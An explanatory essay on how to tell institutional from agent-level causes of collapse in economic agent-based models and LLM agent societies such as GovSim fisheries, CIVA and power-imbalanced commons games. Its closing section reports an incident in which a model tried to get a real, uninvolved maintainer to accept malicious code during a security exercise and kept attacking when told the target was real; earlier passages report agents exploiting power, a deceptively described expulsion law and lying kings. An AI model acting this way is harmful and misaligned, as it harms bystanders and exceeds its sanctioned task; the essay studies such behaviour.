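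The imbalance can come from institutions, through high interest rates, or from agents, through firms that overreact to bad news. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would have to vary the interest rate and the hiring rule separately, trying several values of each. Someone who tested only rates of 1% and 1.9% would conclude that the interest rate hardly mattered.

Crises can also develop without an outside shock. In the simpler model, a firm goes bankrupt when its debt reaches a set multiple of its wage bill. If this limit is neither very low nor very high, many firms drift towards it together. The first bankruptcies reduce households' savings, so households buy less and more firms go over the limit, causing a wave of bankruptcies and a sharp rise in unemployment. In one set of simulations, these crises disappeared when households bore the cost of no more than about 81% of bankruptcies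 and healthy firms covered the rest.

### Can models with so many settings be trusted?

Agent-based models have many adjustable numbers, or parameters, and critics suspect that a researcher could choose them to produce almost any result. The model by Ashraf and colleagues has 33. The researchers took many of the values from American data and earlier studies, but chose 13 by hand so that 13 of the model's results would resemble real ones, so this resemblance is weak evidence that the model is right. It is more reassuring that the model also reproduced patterns they had not used to choose those values, including the tendency for job vacancies to fall as unemployment rises, and that their main results held up under changes of 25% in almost every parameter.

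Gualdi and colleagues accept the criticism and recommend mapping a model's behaviour before fitting it to data. Their simpler model has nine main parameters, but only two, the ratio of hiring to firing and the debt limit, strongly affect the kind of economy that results. The others mostly shift the boundaries between these kinds. A map shows whether a finding holds across a wide range of parameter values or depends on one lucky choice. Mapping an AI society this way would be much more expensive, since every run requires many calls to a language model.

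The Lucas critique is a more serious problem for predicting a policy's effects. According to *Economic World Model* (2026), Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a new policy changes people's expectations and decisions, so rules of behaviour estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. *ADAGE* (2025) applies this criticism to traditional agent-based models because their agents' rules are usually fixed.

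Suppose agents sharing the pooled reserve work a little less hard once they know it will support them, and their chance of earning 2 credits falls from 50% to 45%. The pool's chance of running out within 15 days then rises from about 1% to roughly 14%. That is still far below the 45% chance of running out that each agent faced alone, but a model with fixed behaviour would have badly underestimated the risk.

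Dosi and colleagues acknowledge that their firms' rules stay fixed and suggest letting them adapt. Ashraf and colleagues partly did this. They originally gave every shop the same markup, the percentage it adds to its costs when setting prices, and found that many results depended heavily on the number they chose. They then gave new shops different markups and let competition determine which survived, so the average markup could change with the policy. *ADAGE* goes further by letting agents learn new rules as their environment changes, while the environment also adapts to them.

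Language models are another way to make agents adapt. *EconAI* (2026) uses them to make decisions for households and firms without hand-written rules or special training. An LLM agent can read about a new benefit and decide to work less, which an agent with a fixed work rule can't do. But this adaptability makes an ablation harder to interpret. If a court reduces theft among LLM agents, it may have removed the profit from stealing, or the mention of a court in the prompt may have made them more cautious. Fixed rules are less realistic, but they make it much easier to isolate the institution's effect.

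### When a stabilizer adds a new danger

Stabilizers can also create risks. Gualdi and colleagues tested a central bank that raised firms' debt limit from 2 to 10 times their wage bill whenever unemployment exceeded 10%. This made crises milder but more frequent, as if the rescue had kept the economy from fully releasing its built-up stress. Measuring only the worst day of each crisis would make the policy look successful, so it is important to also record how often crises happen.

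Rules that protect one part of a society can weaken the whole. Ashraf and colleagues compared their ordinary banks with riskier ones, which could lend up to 90% of the value of a customer's collateral instead of 50% and had to hold much less capital of their own. In the worst tenth of runs, the riskier banks failed more often (3.1% a year, compared with 0.84%), but average unemployment was lower (7.8%, compared with 11%) because they kept lending when shops most needed it.

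In the model, a healthy bank replaces each failed one, so this result may seem too favourable to risky banks. Ashraf and colleagues therefore added crooks who borrow money to open a shop and never repay it. Established banks can recognise them, but a replacement bank can't for its first 48 weeks and charges everyone more to cover the losses. In the worst runs, the riskier banks still gave better results when four of the 48 potential shop owners in each market were crooks, but the safer banks gave better results when six were.

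## Add one institution at a time to AI societies

Researchers can also add one stabilizer at a time to a society of LLM agents while keeping the language model and the resource the same. Unemployment benefits in an economic model pay out automatically, but LLM agents have to understand an institution and decide to use it. They may starve even when their society has a treasury, because they never voted to open it.

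This happened in GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's lawmaking fishery. Rehm ran each of eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral five times in each condition, for 40 runs per condition. Agents in the comparison runs fished the same lake and could talk, but they couldn't make laws.

### Lawmaking on three lakes

On the lake with plenty of fish, 75.0% of communities with laws stayed intact, compared with 52.5% of those without. Rehm paired each run that had laws with one that didn't, using the same model and random seed. Both runs ended the same way in 25 of the 40 pairs. In the other 15, only the community with laws stayed intact 12 times, and only the one without laws 3 times. If laws made no difference, each of these 15 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time. Correcting for Rehm's six comparisons raises this figure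 to 21%.

The models also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Claude Haiku 4.5's intact runs rose from zero to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4's fell from three to one.

The middle lake has exactly enough fish for five agents over twelve rounds. Only 2 of 40 communities stayed intact there, with or without laws. On the harshest lake, which can't feed all five, Rehm also tested three changes to the lawmaking version. One let a single agent enact laws without a vote, another gave agents more time to reason, and the third added the treasury of 100 units.

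| Harshest lake | Intact runs out of 40 | Average members left in round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0 | 0.45 |
| Laws by majority vote | 1 | 0.45 |
| Laws by one dictator | 6 | 0.47 |
| Majority vote and extended reasoning | 11 | 0.82 |
| Majority vote and a treasury | 11 | 1.40 |

The treasury and extended reasoning worked equally often but in opposite ways. Most of the communities that the treasury saved divided it among their members and kept all five, while all eleven that extended reasoning saved had expelled somebody. Extended reasoning isn't an institution, because it changes the agents rather than their environment. A researcher who tested only the treasury would conclude that the society had lacked a reserve, and one who tested only extended reasoning would blame poor planning. Each would have found a remedy that works, but couldn't conclude that it was the only one.

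The result for dictators is weaker and could be due to chance even before correcting for multiple tests. It also depended heavily on which model was dictator. Qwen 3.5 122B had four of the six successes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the other two. Dictators enacted every expulsion law they proposed but made fewer laws than the voting communities, so Rehm can't separate the effect of concentrated power from the effect of making fewer laws.

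### Why the agents rejected laws that could have saved them

With majority voting and no treasury, agents on the harshest lake proposed 118 laws whose previews listed members to be expelled, and passed two. Ninety-one of these would have removed at least two members at once, often including the agent who proposed the law. Members who would have been expelled voted for such laws 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed did so only 18% of the time.

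One of the 91 proposals passed. It was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked members by how long they had been active. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four had voted for it. This was the only intact run under majority rule on the harshest lake, and it had only one agent left.

Agents usually wrote expulsion laws without naming anyone, and the preview then showed whom the law would catch. Agents voted for their own law 66% of the time when it caught others, but only 19% of the time when it caught them. These figures combine the ordinary and treasury conditions.

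A law could avoid this resistance by delaying an expulsion until a later crisis, because the preview then showed no victim. To test whether this caused the difference, Rehm took one such law from a run and changed only a few details. One version removed a member immediately, and its preview named the victim. Another removed a member later, and its preview showed no effects. Agents approved the immediate version 8.3% of the time and the delayed one 54.7% of the time.

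Rehm also replaced the removal with a harmless change, a higher catch limit. Agents approved this about 60% of the time when it took effect immediately and 63% when it was delayed. Expelling someone therefore reduced support for a law by 52 percentage points when the victim was visible, but by only 8 when the removal was delayed.

In two thirds of the votes on the delayed law, the agents' written reasons mentioned the removal, so they hadn't simply missed what the law did. Showing them the full code raised that share to 80%. They then approved fewer laws of both kinds but still strongly preferred the delayed one. A follow-up suggests that timing mattered more than naming the victims. When the preview of an immediate removal gave only the number of victims, the law passed 15% of the time, much closer to the rate for the named version than to the rate for the delayed one.

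### What these votes say about values

An agent that firmly objected to expelling a member should have opposed both versions of the law. A researcher who saw only one vote might call the same agents loyal based on the 8% or ruthless based on the 55%, so neither vote alone shows what goal they favour across settings.

In a separate experiment, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would immediately remove one named member, who was sometimes the voter. Each of the 5,760 votes was a fresh call to a model with no memory of a game. On the harshest lake, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A short note about communal duty raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest cut it to 2.5%.

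The communal note calls it a virtue to be willing to "enact hard rules" that make a fellow agent leave when the group's survival requires it. This comes close to telling the agent how to vote, so the 91% may partly measure obedience. Rehm's conclusion that the agents have almost no stable disposition towards sacrifice may therefore be too strong.

Some patterns held up. When there were plenty of fish, the notes hardly changed whether agents accepted their own removal, which suggests that agents considered whether their removal would help anyone. Agents also cared about procedure. A note requiring a documented violation and a prior warning cut approval for removing another member by 28 percentage points, while a note that the removed agent would not survive cut it by only 10. Agents reported an ethical concern in more than 90% of votes in every condition, but they were prompted to say whether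 they had one, so this is weak evidence that they would have raised one unprompted.

### Sanctions that agents can decline

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) offered agents a ready-made institution and let them decide whether to join, whereas Rehm's agents had to invent their own. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents choose between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and one whose members can't. They then decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into their group's project, which multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally.

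If all seven join the group with sanctions, a member gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them, because contributing would return only 20 × 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 4.6, to that member. Each token that another member spends on punishment takes three from the target. If the other six spend one token each, the free rider loses 18 and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. The institution is therefore strong enough to support cooperation, but only if members use the sanctions.

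| Agents | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

People in the 2006 experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and 92.9% of them were in the group with sanctions by the end. The Llama agents did about as well. The o3-mini agents always joined that group but contributed about half their tokens whatever happened, and most o1-mini agents stayed out and contributed nothing. So a high membership rate doesn't prove that sanctions are working, and if the rate is low, the agents who most needed restraint may have stayed out.

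People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, at a ratio of 1.66 to 1, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Rewards waste no tokens, because the recipient gains what the giver spends. But they have to be repeated every round, while a credible threat of punishment uses no tokens as long as everyone obeys. To make contributing 20 tokens as profitable as keeping them, each of the other six members would have to give every contributor about 2.6 tokens per round.

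Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperated less than the others. But extended reasoning helped in Rehm's fishery, so whether more reasoning helps or hurts seems to depend on the simulated world.

Every group had the sanctioning option, so the study shows which models used it but not how they would have behaved without it. Hugo Dante's *From swords to syntax* (2025), which Rehm cites, addresses this more directly by comparing LLM agents in a commons with and without sanctions.

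*Restitution Over Deterrence* gives sanctions a harder test by adding a greedy outsider to a fishery. The outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds despite social pressure from the other agents. When a majority could vote to return the offender's catch to the lake, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models.

Returning the catch to the lake repairs the damage as well as removing the profit. Suppose four fishers take 10 tons each from a lake of 100 and an outsider takes 40. If a court only fined the outsider, the remaining 20 tons would double to 40. If it returned the outsider's catch, 60 tons would remain and the lake would refill. The outsider was greedy throughout, so a rescue by an institution doesn't prove that every agent had good values.

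### Courts, and the belief in courts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, began by studying punishment without a court. They gave 10,000 simulated people profiles based on national statistics and offered each a choice between two legal actions and a crime, such as shoplifting from a luxury store. They then varied the prompt's description of the likely punishment. Crime rose sharply when they wrote that people rarely got into trouble for it, and fell as they described more severe punishment.

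Reading about punishment was enough to change the agents' behaviour in this experiment, since none of them went to court. To separate a court's effect from the effect of announcing it, an investigator could also test a sham court that the prompts announce but that never punishes anyone. If theft fell by the same amount under both courts, the announcement would explain the drop, at least until the agents noticed that no one was being fined.

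Wang and colleagues also simulated disputes over worker exploitation, with language models writing laws, judging cases and setting penalties. One setting randomly altered verdicts to simulate corruption. A transparent and adaptable legal system protected vulnerable workers better, although exploitation and the attempts to stop it kept changing in response to each other.

Wrong verdicts weaken a court's deterrent because some offenders escape fines and some innocent agents pay them. Suppose a theft gains 6 credits, the fine is 10, and the court hears accusations against both thieves and honest agents. With perfect verdicts, honesty saves an agent 10 credits in fines. If one verdict in five is wrong, a thief expects to pay 8 credits and an honest agent 2. Honesty then saves only 6, the same amount theft gains, so the court no longer deters theft. An investigator who adds a court and sees no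 improvement should check its verdicts before concluding that courts don't help.

### Contracts work better than reputations, at least in small games

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several institutions across six models and four small games. They told every agent to maximise its own points, so the agents' stated goal was selfish throughout.

In one of the games, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore gains a player 1 point whatever the other does. The players can reverse this by agreeing to a contract that requires anyone who defects to give the other 2 points. A lone defector then ends up with 1 point and its partner with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other does.

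Repeating the game can also make cooperation worthwhile, because players can punish defection in later rounds. The same kind of threat lets patient fishers conserve a lake. With an 80% chance of another round each time, each player can expect 10 points if both always cooperate, while a player who defects in the first round and faces defection in every later round can expect only 7.

The table shows how close the agents came to full cooperation, where 0% is what they earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

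| Institution | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record and the records of its past partners | 23% |
| Changing partners, with only each partner's own record | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these institutions can sustain full cooperation among rational, selfish players, but each also leaves an equilibrium in which everyone defects. The range from 23% to 80% therefore comes from how well the agents used the institutions. Agents did worse when they could also see the records of their partners' past partners, so the extra information seems to have hurt.

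In a further calculation, models that scored well became more common in the population and those that scored badly died out. Cooperation approached 100% with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell to about 2% with no institution. An institution can therefore change which agents become common as well as how each one behaves.

Reputation did far better in another study. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had 20 agents rate one another after each meeting, pass on gossip and decide whom to meet again. They ran three scenarios five times each, mainly with GPT-4o mini. At the end, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma averaged 93% with this system and 9% without it. It averaged 85% and 19% in a voluntary energy-saving programme, and 98% and 17% in an investment game.

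They also removed gossip and ratings separately. Removing gossip lowered cooperation only slightly, to 90%, 81% and 96%, while removing ratings lowered it to 46%, 29% and 26%. Ratings therefore contributed much more to cooperation than gossip did. Gossip may have had little effect partly because about 90% of it in the energy-saving scenario was positive, which would teach agents little about whom to avoid.

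In the two studies, "reputation" referred to different institutions. Ren's agents could refuse to meet an exploitative neighbour, so an agent with a bad reputation could lose its partners. Tewolde's agents had to play whichever partner they drew. Some of Ren's agents also started with prosocial preferences, while all of Tewolde's had selfish instructions. An investigator adding "a reputation system" to an AI town therefore has to specify what happens to an agent with a bad reputation.

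Ren's system asked agents to assess their own reputation after each meeting. This may also have improved their behaviour by reminding them to act well, which has little to do with information. A version equivalent to a sham court would have agents write these assessments but never show them to anyone again, including the agent that wrote them.

Agents can also judge a contract more easily when they know the reward for every action. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) points out that people often cooperate without this knowledge, relying on rules of thumb, conversation and punishment. It proposes a commons without explicit rewards, in which agents copy successful peers and punish those who break norms. The 80% figure for contracts might not hold in a town where agents have to discover what their actions are worth.

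### Leaders without power over the catch

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders to the fishery that Piatti and colleagues built. A leader proposes a policy for each round, sees everyone's true catch and opens the discussion, but the agents still decide how much to fish. Groups that elected a leader each round caught 55.4% more fish in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without one.

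How long groups survived depended more on who led them than on whether they had a leader. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, those without a leader lasted an average of 1.9 of the 6 rounds. Groups with a permanent leader lasted 1.1 rounds if the leader was told to be competitive and 5.8 if the leader was prosocial. Groups with elections averaged 4.5. So elections helped groups avoid bad leaders, but they weren't necessary for success. In mixed groups, competitive candidates often received no votes.

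The comparison with leaderless groups does not isolate the effect of elections, because the groups also had different members. The leaderless groups had only neutral agents, while each group with elections included four candidates with assigned social values, some of them altruistic or prosocial. Altruistic GPT-4o candidates typically took 3 to 5 units a round, although each agent could sustainably take 6.25 on average. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having members who fished less, whether or not they held office. A cleaner ablation would use the same eight agents in both groups and remove only the office and the election from one.

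### A king who can take the rest

An institution can also destroy a working society. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. What they leave doubles each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the "boss" version, one agent has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the "king" version, the last agent to choose can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

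All four agents in a run used the same model. The table covers six of the eleven models Borah tested and shows how many of each model's five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

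GPT-5 agents preserved the pool in every run as equals and in none under a king. Removing the king would have been enough to prevent collapse, but someone who saw only the runs with a king might blame the model's character or propose adding another institution. Even having a boss, who could take no more than anyone else, made collapse more likely for four of the six models.

A far-sighted selfish king would have kept the pool alive, so the collapses don't by themselves show that power revealed the kings' selfishness. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Suppose the three other agents take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who also takes $15 earns 5 + 15 = 20 points, and the pool refills. A king who takes all $75 earns 25 points and ends the game. If the first case repeats for twelve rounds, the king earns 240 points, nearly ten times as much.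 The GPT-4o and o3 kings whose runs lasted took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last, roughly as a king acting in long-term self-interest would.

Borah tested whether the other kings understood the game. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable catch in all 50 test questions, but as king it took 96% of what the others left, and the pool never lasted beyond the first round. All six models scored at least 92% on questions about whether to take everything immediately or preserve the pool. Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour, not a failure of reasoning, caused the collapses. But although the models could work out the answer when asked, the kings may not have made the same calculation before acting, so poor planning remains a possible explanation.

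### When a rescue fails

If adding an institution prevents a collapse, it was enough to save those agents in that world. If the society still collapses, the result is harder to interpret, because the institution may never have operated. The investigator should first check the run's records to see how far the agents got in setting it up and using it.

| What happened | What to check next |
|---|---|
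| No agent tried to use the institution | Whether the agents understood it, and whether using it was costly |
| Agents tried, but a vote or rule stopped them | Who stood to lose, and what the voters saw |
| The institution operated, but weakly or late | Whether a stronger or earlier version works |
| It operated as intended and the society still collapsed | Another missing institution, or the agents themselves |

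Rehm's treasury runs include several of these cases. GPT-5.4 Nano's agents produced no valid laws in five runs, so the treasury stayed shut, and every community failed. Those runs provide almost no evidence about whether a reserve could have helped. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents passed about 30 of their 47 proposals, but their communities also failed every time, so the problem was what the laws did or how the agents fished. Qwen 3.5 Flash's agents passed a much smaller share of their proposals, yet all five of their communities kept every member.

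An institution may also go unused because one member bears the burden of using it while the whole group benefits. In the game with sanctions, a member who pays to punish a free rider helps everyone, so each member would rather someone else paid. Voting on an expulsion has a similar problem, because the community gains from having fewer members to feed while the expelled member bears the loss.

The fair comparison is between all 40 runs that had the institution and all 40 that didn't, whether or not agents used it. Counting only the runs in which agents used it could make the institution look more effective than it is, because healthy communities may be better at using institutions. On Rehm's harshest lake, all seven communities that first expelled a member in the opening three rounds stayed intact, compared with one of six that waited until round six or later. Rehm notes that the early communities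 may have been likely to survive anyway.

A researcher can test whether an unused institution would have worked by making it operate automatically. For example, Rehm's treasury could cover each hungry member's shortfall without a vote. If the communities then survived, their failure to agree on using the reserve would explain the earlier collapses. If they still emptied the lake, the researcher would have to look at how they fished.

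## Change the agents and keep the world fixed

The reverse test keeps a world's rules, resources and starting positions but replaces its agents. If the new society survives where the old one collapsed, something about the old agents contributed to the collapse, though not necessarily their values.

Swapping one language model for another, as Emergence AI did between its towns, can change more than the agents' values. The new model may also foresee consequences better or follow its prompt more closely. A model that follows its prompt closely will look vicious or gentle depending on whether the town's prompts encourage conflict or sharing.

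Suppose fishing societies run on model A collapse in 80 runs out of 100, and those run on model B collapse in 20. A researcher reruns both with a forecast that shows each agent how its catch would affect the lake. If A's societies now collapse in 30 runs and B's still collapse in 20, the gap has shrunk from 60 runs to 10, so most of it probably came from poor foresight. Without the forecast, the researcher might have concluded that A was greedier.

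Another option is to keep the same model and change only a few sentences of its prompt. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this to study how agents' relationships affect their fishing in GovSim. All the agents in a team run on the same model, so a difference in ability can't be mistaken for leadership or exploitation.

### A community with rewritten values

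Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to study values in CIVA, their community of factory workers. All its residents run on GPT-4o. The researchers took ten values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, power, security and tradition, and had GPT-4o write two prompts for each, one to strengthen the value and one to remove it. The prompt that removes benevolence begins "You reject benevolence. You act with indifference toward others' needs". The residents had no other role or personality.

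Each day, the residents exchange messages and can work, explore, give resources away, spend resources to create a new resident or attack someone. An attacker with 2 units more than its target succeeds 88% of the time. A successful attacker kills the target and takes all its resources, while a failed attack has no effect. These rules reward killing. If two residents hold 8 units each, attacking gains 4 units on average, or about four days of food.

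Food is also short at first because factories with few workers are inefficient. In a simplified version with three equal factories and 25 residents spread evenly among them, the factories would produce 16.7 units a day, but the residents need about 25. Their savings of about 8 units each would cover the shortfall for 24 days. A single merged factory with the same workers would produce 24.9 units a day. The community can therefore keep nearly everyone alive, but only if enough residents pay for mergers in time.

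Removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Strengthening power or stimulation (a taste for excitement and risk) kept the population low. Changing conformity made almost no difference. Removing tradition caused a brief boom, apparently because residents were more willing to accept newcomers and new partnerships.

In runs where half the residents received the prompt, Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many members each community could lose and still recover. They looked for two population levels at which a community neither grows nor shrinks. A community tends to return to the upper level after a small loss, but it keeps shrinking if it falls below the lower one. The number it can lose is the difference between the two levels.

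| Value removed | Members the community could lose and still recover |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 |
| Power | 11.2 |
| Tradition | 21.4 |

Surprisingly, strengthening and removing the value of power both did damage. Residents without it opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little reason to expand, and the community dwindled. So a value can be critical to a society's survival without being good or bad in itself.

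The result for security has another possible explanation. The prompt that removes security includes an instruction to accept instability and not to put safety before exploration. Residents who follow this instruction may fail to save, which would look just like poor planning. So keeping the model fixed doesn't guarantee that planning stays the same.

### Where the community tips

The researchers also varied the share of residents who received each prompt, from none to all in steps of 25 percentage points. The outcome often changed abruptly at an intermediate share, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. According to the main text, removing benevolence has its sharpest effect at around 25% and strengthening power at around 75%. In an appendix, the abrupt change for benevolence comes at around 50%, and the population with strengthened power is already approaching zero at that share.

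The experiment was too small to settle this. It compared five shares, with three runs of each and, according to the appendix, 15 residents at the start. Chance also determined which residents received the prompt, so the actual share varied. At a nominal 25%, nearly a quarter of runs would have either fewer than two or more than five residents with the prompt. The results suggest that a community can tip well before all its members change, but they don't give a reliable threshold.

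Runs on a Mistral model showed similar patterns, as did tests of benevolence in a larger community of 100 residents. Zhang and colleagues caution that the set of critical values may depend on CIVA's scarcity and lack of regulation.

### Instructed values and trained values

An agent told to reject benevolence may not behave like one whose training left it without any. Zhang and colleagues tested their prompts with a standard values questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored 5.5 for benevolence with no prompt, 5.9 with the prompt that strengthens it, and 1.2 with the prompt that removes it. The collapse therefore came from values very different from those GPT-4o normally expresses.

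In people, values tend to vary together. Those who care more about benevolence, for example, usually care less about power. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the prompts changed related values in the directions this pattern predicts. The average scores were between 0.47 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call high, but related values moving up or down at random would also score about 0.5 on average. The prompts reliably changed the value they targeted, but there is little sign that they also changed related values in the way that is usual in people.

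Instructed values may also be easier to change than trained ones. Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to a fishery, and in one run it reduced its large initial catches after the others discussed the group's norm with it. Zhang and colleagues accept that prompts create temporary tendencies, and don't extend their findings to values that models learn in training.

CIVA is therefore good evidence of what can happen when agents act on certain values, but it isn't evidence that any model has those values unprompted. To test that, a researcher could fine-tune copies of one model on sets of examples that differ only in the values they express, then put the copies in the same world without value prompts. The researcher would also need to check that the training hadn't made one copy worse at planning.

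### Did the agents foresee the damage?

The original GovSim study is still a good example of how to test for poor planning, although its models date from 2024 or earlier. The best model, GPT-4o, failed to sustain the shared resource for the full year in nearly half its runs. For eight of the 13 models in the main results, the resource lasted less than two months on average.

Piatti and colleagues gave the models four short tests of 150 questions each. The tests covered how the resource grows, how much an agent should take when it decides alone, and how much everyone can safely take, both when the model is told that all take equal amounts and when it isn't. The scores predicted survival well. Scores on the test of individual choices accounted by themselves for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, and no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time.

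This correlation doesn't prove that poor foresight caused the collapses. Models that are good at arithmetic tend to be newer and larger, and their developers may also have trained them to be more cooperative. Because so many models failed almost immediately, the correlation also depends heavily on the few that did well.

An experiment with the prompt gives stronger evidence. In philosophy, universalization means judging whether an action is acceptable by asking, "What if everybody does that?" Piatti and colleagues applied this idea by warning agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated sustainable amount. Agents with the warning survived four months longer on average and collected 29 more units. The rules and the models stayed the same, and the prompt didn't ask the agents to be kinder.

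However, the warning helps agents in several ways at once. It predicts the consequence of overuse, gives every agent the same target and raises a moral question. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), agents receive the warning while they decide how much to take, so it also reminds them at the moment of decision. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits the warning from its own version of GovSim because the warning would supply reasoning that the agents should produce themselves.

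A researcher could test these kinds of help separately. Some groups would receive only a forecast, such as "if the total catch is 60 tons, the lake will hold 80 next month". Other groups would receive only a suggested catch of 10 tons, with no explanation, and others only the moral question, with no numbers. If the forecast alone saved the lake, the agents had probably lacked foresight. If the suggested catch alone worked as well, they may only have needed a common target.

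Newer models seem to do better, though the comparison is rough. The 13 models in the 2024 results preserved the resource in about 13% of runs on average. On Rehm's most generous lake, which has the same capacity and growth rate as the lake in the 2024 tests, the eight newer models kept their communities intact in 52.5% of runs without any laws. Rehm's test was harder in one respect, because agents starve if they catch too little and have no savings.

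GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents with equal power also preserved the pool in Borah's game, but that game rewards agents for what they leave behind, which makes restraint easier. Even with that reward, o4-mini failed more often than not, although it is newer than GPT-4o and designed for reasoning. Poor planning is also still a plausible explanation for the failures of 2026 models in other worlds, such as the drained energy reserve.

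Giving the same model more time to reason is another way to change its planning, but it can change other behaviour too. In Rehm's harshest fishery, every community that extended reasoning saved had expelled somebody, so the agents may have planned better, become more willing to sacrifice a member, or both.

A quiz can also mislead if the agents don't use what they know, as may have happened with Borah's GPT-4o-mini kings. It is best to ask right before a decision, in the same conversation, with a question such as "How many fish will be left next month if you take this many?" The question may work as a reminder, so some groups should make the same decision without being asked.

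### Remove the reason to do harm

Once it is clear that the agents understand the consequences, a researcher can change their incentive to do harm. One way is to offer a harmless action with a slightly higher reward. If a theft brings in 5 credits, for example, a delivery job that takes equally long could pay 6. Selfish agents that understand the offer should then stop stealing. The result would be harder to interpret if the job also paid 5, because a purely selfish agent would have no reason to prefer either and might still steal about half the time.

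Another is to gradually reduce the profit from harming others. On the two-month lake described earlier, a fisher who takes 20 tons instead of 10 gains 6 tons and costs the others 16. A fee on the larger catch reduces the gain without changing the harm. An agent that values each ton of its neighbours' fish at *w* and each ton of its own at 1 takes the larger catch only when its gain is more than 16*w*.

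| Fee | Fisher's gain from taking 20 | It takes 20 only if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 7 | −1 | −0.06 |

A fisher that takes 20 tons when the fee is 2 but stops when it is 5 has a weight between 0.06 and 0.25, so it cares about its neighbours a little. One that continues when the fee is 7 loses a ton and harms them. Selfishness can't explain this, because a selfish agent has a weight of zero and would stop to avoid the loss. The agent may want to do harm, but it may also have misunderstood the fee or be acting out a role.

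In CIVA, agents could still have a selfish reason to attack even if a researcher changed the rules so that a victim's resources were destroyed instead of going to the attacker. The factories divide their output among the workers, so killing a colleague can raise everyone else's share. In a single merged factory with 24 workers, each would receive about 1.04 units a day; with 12 workers, each would receive 1.79.

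### Acting a part

A language model may behave badly because it is playing a character. The simplest check is to rewrite the aggressive roles and the tool descriptions in neutral language and leave everything else unchanged. In Emergence World, the conflict mediator's instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" could become "help residents settle disputes". The tool descriptions matter because one that recommends arson to vengeful characters may still lead an agent to play such a character.

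If the violence disappears without the original roles, those roles were necessary for it, at least with that model. If it continues, role-play becomes a less likely explanation. The researcher should also give the aggressive roles to a model that behaved peacefully. If that model stays peaceful, it is more resistant to its instructions. A model whose behavior changes with every role provides little evidence of stable values.

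Agents may also behave differently because they doubt that the world is real. An agent that thinks it is in a game may see no harm in stealing from a character, while one that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

A researcher could run the same town but vary what the agents are told about it. Some agents would read that their neighbours are simulated, and others that their actions affect real people's accounts, though nobody would actually be harmed. If theft fell sharply in the second version, the agents might have committed the original crimes because they thought they were playing a game. If it didn't, the explanation that they "thought it was only a simulation" would be much weaker.

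### When telling a model that its target was real made no difference

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why this explanation needs testing. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept malicious code. The model's reasoning described the maintainer as part of the simulation. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

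*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulated environment. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet connection was real. The more statements they added, the more often the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 statements.

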